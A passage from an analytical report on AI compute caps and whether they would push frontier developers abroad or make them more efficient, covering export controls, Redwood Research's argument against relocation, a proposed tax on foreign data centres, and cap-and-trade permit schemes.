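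Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Several competitors endorsed the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

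The third step is the weakest, as Amodei partly concedes. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he accepts a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protect American models from theft.

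*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, explains why a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hard to verify. Amodei models such a limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but no outside observer can measure how fast an AI system is improving itself, and a data centre training a model looks much like one answering requests. A cap on compute would be somewhat easier to check, because inspectors can at least count chips.

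President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, and said he wanted to keep that lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said some guardrails were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. He then wrote on social media that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports.

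Trump and Amodei agree that the United States must not fall behind China, but they disagree about whether it can slow down and still stay ahead. In the formula above, Amodei wants to reduce both r and q, while Trump sees no reason to reduce r. Neither man's argument depends on American companies moving abroad.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he questions the assumption, shared by the arguments above, that a small advantage in the best models would turn into military dominance, which also depends heavily on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a brief Chinese lead would matter little, the case against a unilateral cap is weaker, even if China is likely to overtake the United States.

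The column in The New Indian Express also describes a formal model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. There are four possible cases: both players pause willingly, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Verification would help most in the third case. The column places Amodei's essay in the fourth, and reports that in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. If so, export controls might delay China in overtaking the leader but would not remove its reason to race.

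Chinese state media gave little sign that Beijing would accept a limit on American terms. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily saw the essay as an attempt to slow China's progress but also called for cooperation on risks neither country could manage alone.

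In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival, which is substantial but not enough on its own to let the rival overtake.

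### What happened after developers warned of leaving

The prediction that developers will move can be checked against what they have done in the past. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

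His warning was about serving European customers, since OpenAI did its main development work in the United States. EU lawmakers were still negotiating at the time, and the final Act differed from the draft he had criticised, so we can't tell from OpenAI's decision to stay what it would have done under that draft. Companies have reason to issue such warnings even if they don't intend to leave, because the warnings are easy to make and may persuade lawmakers to soften a bill.

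In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener that Wiener's bill, SB 1047, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving out would not exempt them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so nobody could test Kwon's prediction.

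SB 53 did become law, and no frontier developer appears to have left California because of it. xAI is an ambiguous case because it has since become part of SpaceX, which is based in Texas. But Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and blamed a California law about gender identity in schools. He also publicly supported SB 1047.

Anthropic backed SB 53 and has since asked for stricter federal rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's proposal for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Critics suspect self-interest, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's September proposals an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. If he is right, some large developers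 may stay because regulation benefits them, but they might not see the same benefit in a cap that stopped their own next model.

These cases give good reason to doubt warnings of departure over disclosure and testing rules, but they remain weak evidence about a cap.

### What the view predicts

If a country imposed a binding cap, the two versions of the view would imply different observable changes. The table lists the changes expected if overtaking causes leakage and those expected if it doesn't, each relative to what would have happened without the cap.

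| What to observe | Developers move | Rivals overtake, with leakage | Rivals overtake, without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home developers' training compute abroad | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Foreign rivals' training compute | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Makers of the best models | Home developers, at foreign sites | Foreign rivals | Foreign rivals |
| World training compute | Little change | Falls by less than the home cut | Falls by the full home cut |

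If a cap pushes AI development abroad, companies should first rent more foreign chips, because renting is much faster than building a data centre. Orders for new sites abroad would follow, perhaps before the cap took effect, and should come from companies whose planned training runs exceeded it. A similar expansion abroad by developers well below the cap would suggest another cause, such as cheap foreign electricity.

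Overtaking would take longer to detect. Chinese models were already catching up, so they could close the gap after an American cap even if the cap had no effect. The test is whether the gap closes faster after the cap than it did before. If the cap clearly stopped planned training runs, but home developers added no compute abroad and the gap closed no faster, both versions of the view would be wrong about that cap.

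## The case that developers cannot leave

The prediction that developers will move abroad assumes that their government will let them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a US president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would, even if the company was trying to escape strict federal rules on AI. The argument concerns a company that wants to free itself completely from American authority, which would require moving its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including the weights (trained parameters) of its models.

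### How a president could block a departure

Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the federal rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. A company that ships its own chips out of the country is exporting them, even if it sells nothing. Redwood Research says the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress, and cites the restrictions on exports to the Chinese company Huawei as a precedent.

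The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that moved abroad without its chips would still need foreign landlords, banks or suppliers, so the act could apply to it too. People who break either law can go to prison.

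Leaving in secret would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. The developer would also need help from cloud providers, shipping companies and banks, and any American company that helped would be breaking the law.

If the company instead abandoned its American assets and started again, it would need new data centres. Redwood Research says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which provide most of the data centres that developers use, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The American government could also press chip manufacturers not to sell the company replacement chips by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The company would lose its American investors, and essentially every major international bank would have to avoid it to keep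 doing business in the United States. Employees could still leave one by one with their own savings, though Redwood Research doubts that they could remember enough to compete with the companies they had left.

The argument also depends on the president being willing to use these powers. Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada. It expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support blocking an exit, even to an ally. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The United States has pressured allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

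A training cap complicates that forecast. The US government would stop companies from leaving in large part to protect the American lead, and a government that caps training has already accepted slower progress at home. It would still want to stop companies from evading its own rule. But officials who cared most about the lead might rather let an American company train its next model in Finland than see a Chinese company overtake it.

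### What the export rules cover now

Before November 2026, American rules required a licence to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company with headquarters in China or certain other states, wherever the chips were going, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries on 19 November. An American developer could therefore ship its chips to most of Europe, or to Canada, without a licence.

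The premise that moving chips is an export is thus correct. A president could forbid such moves, but the law does not forbid them today. The November rule supports Redwood Research's claim that this could change quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on a Sunday, and it took effect that Thursday, without a vote in Congress and before the public had commented.

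The rule also favours companies that stay American. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a recipient in the five added countries needs no licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose that exemption.

Model weights are harder to control. Redwood Research writes that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but no export control specific to weights is now in force. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, created one that exempted models with published weights. The November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

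A president could still try to block a transfer of weights under IEEPA. However, the act exempts "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. Redwood Research adds that a transfer would be easy to detect, because a very capable model would appear abroad without the long training runs needed to make it. Detection would do little to stop a transfer if it was legal.

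This gap matters less for a training cap than it first appears, because a capped developer wants to train its next model and needs chips to do that. The weights of its current model would give it a head start, since it could continue training from them instead of beginning again, but it couldn't get far without a large data centre abroad.

### Training abroad without leaving

A company can get that data centre without giving up its American headquarters, staff or investors. If a cap applied only to training in the United States, the company could rent chips in another country, which would still count as relocation.

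Redwood Research acknowledges that companies can rent compute, but replies that the US government would still have power over those that rely on American cloud providers. This is a good reply if the concern is that companies will flee American authority, but a weaker one if the concern is a cap on training compute, because the government would have to use that power against training that the cap didn't forbid.

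Renting out computing power is also harder to regulate than shipping hardware. BIS long advised that providing computing power was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The November rule now applies the export rules to large-scale access by companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, since the bureau had supported a bill, not yet law, to expand its powers over remote access. Extending the rule to American customers would probably raise the same question.

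Congress could apply a compute cap to American companies wherever they train models, so that moving training abroad would not exempt them. It has taken a similar approach to data. Digi24's *Marco Rubio le cere diplomaților săi să apere legea* reports, drawing on Reuters, that the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American officials demand information from companies based in the United States even when the data is in another country.

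The foreign capacity developers would need is already under construction, and in one case the White House helped arrange it. In May 2025, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026). Based on the power figures used earlier, one gigawatt could run about 670,000 H100s. A single training run using all of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in four to five days.

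Redwood Research expects even a gradual move of staff and data centres to provoke a substantial backlash. It argues that the government's recent leniency over chip sales wouldn't extend to a departing company, for three reasons: chip sales benefit American firms, they make other countries dependent on American technology, and the government can stop them later if AI becomes more important. But all three reasons also apply to an American company's data centre in an allied country, which helps explain why a government that would block a departure might allow years of expansion overseas.

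That expansion could soon exceed the capacity already at home. If a company doubled its computing capacity every year and built every new site abroad, half of its capacity would be foreign after one year and three-quarters after two. Today's concentration of data centres in the United States would therefore hold developers back mainly in the first year or two after a cap. After that, their ability to leave would depend on whether the government let them install new chips abroad.

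### The location shares in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule was the most detailed American attempt to keep that expansion within limits. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Tier 1 contained 18 close allies, including Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom. Tier 2 contained most other countries, including India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Tier 3 contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and the rule aimed to cut them off from advanced chips.

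An American cloud provider could get a single authorisation to install chips in Tier 2 countries, but only if it kept to these shares of its total AI compute:

- at least 50% in the United States
- at least 75% in the United States and Tier 1 countries together
- no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country

For example, a company with computing capacity equal to a million H100s could have placed up to half of it abroad. It could have placed the equivalent of at most 250,000 H100s in Tier 2 countries, and at most 70,000 in any one of them. It would therefore have needed at least four of these countries to use the full Tier 2 allowance.

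These shares probably wouldn't have made most companies move anything. Citing data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS reports that the United States already had more than 50% of AI data-centre capacity, and that Tier 1 countries together had more than 75%. Individual companies differed from these industry-wide figures. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit. For most other companies, the rule would have restricted later growth abroad.

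The shares also would not have stopped a company from moving its training abroad, because they applied to all AI compute and didn't distinguish training from inference. A company under a domestic training cap could have used its chips in the United States to answer customers' requests and its chips in allied countries to train, without changing any of the shares. The company in the example could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Tier 1 countries, and a fifth of them could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

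Nobody knows how companies would have responded to the rule, because the government never enforced it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't do so, after protests from industry and American allies. In a November 2026 rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the earlier one and said that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Redwood Research cites the 50% requirement as evidence that the US government wants to keep compute at home. But the government abandoned that requirement, which is evidence that it can set this goal aside when companies and allies object.

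The table compares what an American company would have faced under the Diffusion Rule with what it faces now. The comparison is for a data centre that doesn't serve Chinese customers, because serving them can trigger a separate licence requirement.

| Destination for the company's chips | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Allowed, with at least half of all its compute kept in the US | No licence needed |
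| Malaysia | Up to 7% of its compute | No licence needed, but the supplier must report |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 7% of its compute | Licence needed |

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

A day after the rescission took effect, Trump said he wanted to keep American companies' data centres at home by other means. At a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, he first said that companies would not be allowed to build in other countries, then that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". His reason was that "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said he hadn't yet told his officials.

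In the days that followed, the threat did not become a policy. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the news conference, but that none of its releases on the day of the news conference set out a measure. Trump gave no rate, start date or definition of the companies he meant. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* points out that it is also unclear whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. If it didn't, a developer could avoid the tax by renting from a foreign owner.

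Trump's only example was a project in Finland, where Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion across four sites. He had already urged Google on social media to reconsider, and said the company was going there because permits were too hard to get in the United States. According to Freedom Bunker, Finnish authorities later halted work at two of the sites because no environmental assessment had been done for more than 300 hectares of forest. Finland was in Tier 1 under the Diffusion Rule, so the threatened tax would penalise a kind of project that the earlier rule deliberately allowed.

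A tax might also affect other projects. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ترمب يلوّح بـ«ضريبة هائلة» على شركات أميركية تبني مراكز بيانات بالخارج* reports that Meta has started building its first Canadian data centre and that Anthropic has signed a long-term lease on a proposed site in Nova Scotia. Information Age reports that Anthropic would also be the main tenant of a proposed site in Queensland. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, responded to the threat by arguing that American companies need capacity abroad in case something happens to their sites at home.

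Companies also build data centres overseas for reasons unrelated to limits on training. Some governments require data to stay in their territory, and distant servers respond more slowly, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* notes. Both are reasons to run finished models near their users rather than to train them there. But if a cap stopped a company from training at home, it could train on some of the chips in its overseas data centres, depending on how each site's network was built. A government that allowed foreign data centres only for serving customers would need a way to check how the chips were being used.

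Trump would also need authority to impose the tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and he didn't say what legal authority he would use, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, so he would soon need their votes to pass it.

Redwood Research argues that a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs doesn't weaken its case, because tariffs are taxes and its case is for outright restrictions. If that is right, a ban on exporting chips to Finland might be easier to defend in court than a tax on a data centre there. The president could order BIS to add Finland to the countries for which chip exports need a licence, without waiting for Congress. This would stop new shipments from the United States but wouldn't bring back the chips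 already in Finland.

### When another government sets the limit

All of these powers belong to the US federal government, and most of them would not help another government stop a company from moving to the United States.

A single American state has the least control over whether developers leave. California has no export-control system and no emergency powers over foreign transactions, and it can't stop a company from moving its chips to Texas. It also couldn't have prevented the departures that OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned of in the debate over SB 1047. A federal government that wanted to keep AI companies in the country would have little reason to object to their moving between states.

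A developer leaving London or Paris for the United States would not face the penalties that make leaving the United States so hard. Although the EU and the United Kingdom have export controls and could in principle require licences to ship AI chips out, the developer would keep its access to American chips, banks and investors, and might find all three easier to reach. The American government would probably welcome it.

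Many developers could move their training abroad without shipping any hardware. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and has most of its data centres in the United States. If the United Kingdom capped training on its territory, DeepMind's staff could stay in Britain and start the next run on Google's American chips. Mistral, a French developer with no such parent, could respond to a French cap by renting American capacity. To prevent this, a government would have to regulate what its companies and residents do abroad, or restrict the sale of the models they trained there.

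## The case that limits make developers do more with less compute

A developer that can't move its training abroad for several years, or at all, can still look for ways to get more from its remaining compute. Supporters of this view expect a limit to make that search more rewarding, so a country's AI output would fall by less than its compute. They can draw on two ideas from economics: induced innovation, which applies to any input that becomes scarce, and the Porter hypothesis, which applies to regulation.

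### Induced innovation

In 1932 the economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves whichever input has become more expensive. Economic historians have used this idea to explain why some countries mechanised early. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) describes Robert Allen's account of the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in 18th-century Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved less money.

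But Acemoglu shows that scarcity can also discourage innovation. When labour is scarce, fewer workers can use a new machine, so companies earn less from adopting it. Scarcity encourages innovation if better technology lowers the value of one more worker, but slows it if better technology raises that value, as most standard models of economic growth assume.

A short calculation gives the equivalent condition for compute. Suppose the value V of a model depends on effective compute, g × C, where C is training compute and g is the efficiency of the developer's methods. The table shows three ways V might depend on effective compute. Its last column assumes the developer faces no limit and pays a constant price per FLOP.

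| Value of a model | Reward for a small gain in g if C is halved | Compute bought if g doubles and there is no limit |
|---|---|---|
| V = −1/(gC) | Doubles | Falls by 29% |
| V = ln(gC) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| V = √(gC) | Falls by 29% | Doubles |

The top row fits a product that is nearly good enough, such as a translation system with few errors left to remove, while the bottom row fits one that gains new uses as it improves. Developers who spend billions on ever larger training runs presumably think their products are closer to the bottom row, where a cap on compute would reduce the reward for efficiency research.

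However, the calculation leaves out the developer's budget. A company that isn't allowed to buy more compute could spend the leftover money on researchers and better data. Efficiency research could then grow even in the bottom row, provided investors didn't withdraw the money. The returns would probably diminish, because research teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of AI research.

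### The Porter hypothesis

Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that partly or even fully repay the cost of complying. One of their examples is Raytheon, which had to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but the replacement they found lowered costs and improved average quality.

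Porter and van der Linde argue that companies can miss profitable improvements until they are forced to look for them, because managers have limited attention and poor information. Economists object that a company seeking profit would already have found such improvements. But when companies joined a voluntary American programme on efficient lighting, nearly 80% of the projects they reported paid for themselves within two years, though the companies had not carried them out before joining.

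Later researchers split the hypothesis into separate claims. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2007), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, set out three versions that Jaffe and Palmer had distinguished in 1997:

- The weak version holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation.
- The narrow version holds that flexible rules do this better than rules that prescribe a technology.
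- The strong version holds that the innovation saves more than compliance costs.

The weak version is enough to predict that greater efficiency will make up for part of a compute cap. If the strong version were true, developers would end up better off under the cap and would have no reason to leave.

Palmer, Oates and Portney are well-known critics of the strong version. They pointed out that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies, which they considered the only available way to measure the benefits. These cases show that regulation can pay for itself, but they don't establish how often it does.

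Acemoglu finds that the strong version can hold for an industry if the market supplies less new technology than would be worth having and there is little or no regulation to begin with. AI may meet both conditions, since rivals can copy a published training method without paying for it and no country limits training compute yet. But his result concerns a small tax introduced where there was none, so it gives little support to a cap that forbids a company from training its next model.

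### A cap-and-trade model for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply these ideas to computing by proposing a permit market modelled on carbon trading. They cite DeepSeek as an example of scarcity leading to efficiency. The same algebra would work for training, but their scheme covers only inference because they think a cap on all development would be harsh and would damage research.

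Each year, the regulator would give every large AI company a free allocation of allowances:

allowances = FLOP used × benchmark energy per FLOP × assistance factor

The FLOP figure could be a rolling average of recent use. The benchmark might be 90% of the industry's average energy per FLOP, or the level that the best tenth of companies achieve. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that might otherwise relocate. Bornstein and Bedi call such relocation "AI leakage", and they would make the allowances free to prevent it.

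The amount of computing a company can do equals its allowances divided by its energy use per FLOP. Suppose two companies each used 100 units of FLOP and the benchmark is 0.9, so each receives 90 allowances. A company that needs 0.75 units of energy per FLOP can perform 120 units and sell any allowances it doesn't need. One that needs 1.2 can perform only 75, so it must buy allowances, become more efficient or do less computing.

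Without the scheme, a company in the model chooses the number of FLOP, x, that maximises

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as compute grows at a rate set by k, and a is the cost of each FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, each FLOP effectively costs a + b, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. The best choice becomes

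x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, for example, compute falls from 10 units to about 7.1. Saving a unit of compute is now worth 0.02 to the company, twice as much as before.

Bornstein and Bedi derive a fall in compute, and they also find that a company can gain overall if it receives enough free allowances, which in this example means allowances for more than about 8.3 units. But they assume the shape of the error curve, the price of allowances and a fixed level of efficiency, which limits what can be concluded from the model.

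Because efficiency is fixed, the company reduces compute by accepting a worse AI model. In the example, the AI model's error rises from 0.1 to 0.14. The price gives the company a reason to look for better methods, but the economic model doesn't predict whether it will find any.

The assumed price also depends on other companies wanting to buy allowances. If every company were like this one and received allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell, so the price would fall to zero and the incentive would disappear. A regulator can keep the price up only by issuing fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use, which is difficult if allocations follow each company's own growing use. Even then, one company's gain from trading is another's cost, so the industry as a whole can't come out ahead in this model. The model therefore does not support the strong Porter hypothesis.

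The allocation formula also weakens the reward for better algorithms. A company that halved the FLOP needed for each answer could sell its spare allowances at first, but once the rolling average reflected the lower FLOP use, it would receive only half as many. It would keep more of the reward for reducing energy use per FLOP, savings that mostly come from better chips and cooling. Allocating allowances by output would avoid this, but a regulator would need a unit for measuring AI models' output.

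### Risk-weighted permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a permit market for AI training. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the cap, and the auction revenue could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

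The number of permits a run needed would depend on its risk as well as its size. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and the regulator would use their findings to set a multiplier on the run's compute. With a multiplier of 0.8, for example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and with 1.5 it would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26.

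A developer could therefore need 20% fewer permits either by using 20% less compute or by reducing its multiplier by 20%. If improving safeguards cost less than cutting compute, the scheme might produce safer models without making training much more efficient. It could also allow more compute than the regulator expected. A cap of 10^27 permits would allow 10^27 FLOP at an average multiplier of 1, but 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP if better safeguards reduced the average to 0.8.

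Christoph concedes that developers might split their work into runs too small to count as high-stakes. Auctioning permits costs companies more than giving them out for free, so they have a stronger reason to leave. But auctioning doesn't change the reward for saving compute, because using a free permit that it could sell costs a company as much as using one it has to buy.

### What each rule rewards

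Suppose three developers plan training runs of 10^24, 1.2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then discover a method that lets them train the same models with 20% less compute. All three save on chips and electricity whatever the law is, but the additional benefit depends on the law.

| Rule | Planned run of 10^24 | Planned run of 1.2 × 10^25 | Planned run of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above 10^25 | None | Avoids the duties | None |
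| Ban on runs above 10^25 | None | Can train the planned model | Can train a better model than before at 10^25, but not the planned one |
| Permit price on all compute | 20% fewer permits | 20% fewer permits | 20% fewer permits |

A threshold gives developers a reason to save compute only if the savings would bring a run below it. A developer planning a run at five times the threshold would need to cut its compute by 80%, which would probably cost much more than complying. A developer just above the threshold might find it cheaper to change how it counts compute than to use less. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main pre-training run, but under that rule a developer could move compute into later fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats this kind of gaming as a central problem in writing the accounting rules.

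A ban on large runs gives the largest developers a strong reason to improve their methods, since they have no other legal way to train a better model at home. They would use the efficiency gains to build more capable models and keep training up to the limit, so total compute need not fall. According to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), a regulator would have to lower the limit by a factor of 3 to 60 each year to hold capability constant as methods improve.

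A price on compute rewards every saving in proportion to its size, including savings on small runs and failed experiments. This is the kind of flexible rule that the narrow Porter hypothesis favours, but a low price might change very little. Porter and van der Linde expected strict rules to produce more innovation than lax ones, which companies can satisfy with small adjustments.

### Is there anything left to save?

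AI developers already have good reason to economise on compute. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million on the assumptions used earlier, so a 10% saving is worth about $14 million. Sastry and colleagues note that compute makes up a large share of a frontier developer's costs, so managers are unlikely to overlook it as some companies overlooked their lighting. Bornstein and Bedi call existing incentives insufficient, but they also report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold without a permit scheme.

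But a limit would make saved compute worth more than its current price. A permit price of $1 an hour would make the same 10% saving worth $21 million. Under a hard cap, the increase could be much greater because a company couldn't pay to exceed it. Developers would therefore have reason to put more effort into saving compute, but they have presumably already found many of the easier savings.

### Efficiency research needs compute too

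Researchers need compute to test new training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. A limit could therefore slow the research that is supposed to make up for it. A permit price on all compute makes saving compute more valuable, but it also raises the cost of the experiments needed to find those savings.

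Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute needed to develop each one by adding up the compute used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. A quarter used negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

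Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI. The compute used to develop innovations has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP. Barnett's totals combine many smaller runs, so a ban on single runs of that size would probably still permit most of this research, but a tight cap on each company's total compute would not.

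Small experiments may also miss the most valuable methods. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, a cap on training would reduce the gains even from methods developers already know. But the evidence is thin, because the paper extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the runs it describes.

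Researchers disagree about how far extra labour could replace experiments lost to compute limits. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour substitutes easily for research compute in one model but hardly at all in another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Both models were fitted to limited data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that substitution is probably easier in AI research than in the industries economists usually study. Barnett adds that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop. His data come from a time when leading developers had plenty of compute, so they can't show how much these changes would help.

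### Savings may pay for more training

When a method makes training cheaper, developers may respond by training more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reports that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. It gives two reasons. Better methods make very large training runs more attractive by raising their expected performance. As AI gets cheaper, customers also buy more of it to replace other inputs, such as human labour.

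Such a rebound isn't inevitable. Epoch AI notes that most energy studies find that greater efficiency reduces total use, and that American spending on computers stopped growing as a share of the economy after 2000. But if efficiency has been driving up spending on AI compute, frontier AI resembles the bottom row of the first table, where scarcity weakens the reward for efficiency research. The rebound would then count against the induced-innovation argument. The historical pattern doesn't show whether efficiency raised spending, because investors' growing expectations could have raised it anyway.

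Whether a rebound would defeat a limit depends on the rule. A binding cap on total compute prevents a rebound at home, because greater demand for training would raise the price of permits but not total compute. With a fixed tax per FLOP, total compute could rise again. Under a ban on large runs, developers could use their savings for more runs below the size limit.

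## How far earlier rules moved data centres and industry

Governments have not capped training compute, but they have restricted data centres and factories for other reasons, such as protecting personal data, saving electricity and cutting carbon emissions. These cases show how readily companies move, though most of the data centres serve users nearby. A frontier training run does not need to be near users, so it can be located further away, but it needs a much larger site.

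### Laws that keep personal data at home

The widest study of regulation and data-centre location, *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), looks at laws on sending personal data abroad. These laws draw computing into a country, whereas a training cap would push it out, but both make one location harder to use than another. The study combines a commercial database of data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 with a scale of how strict each country's law is, from 0 (no rules) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is at level 4, and 71 countries had adopted a law at least that strict by 2024.

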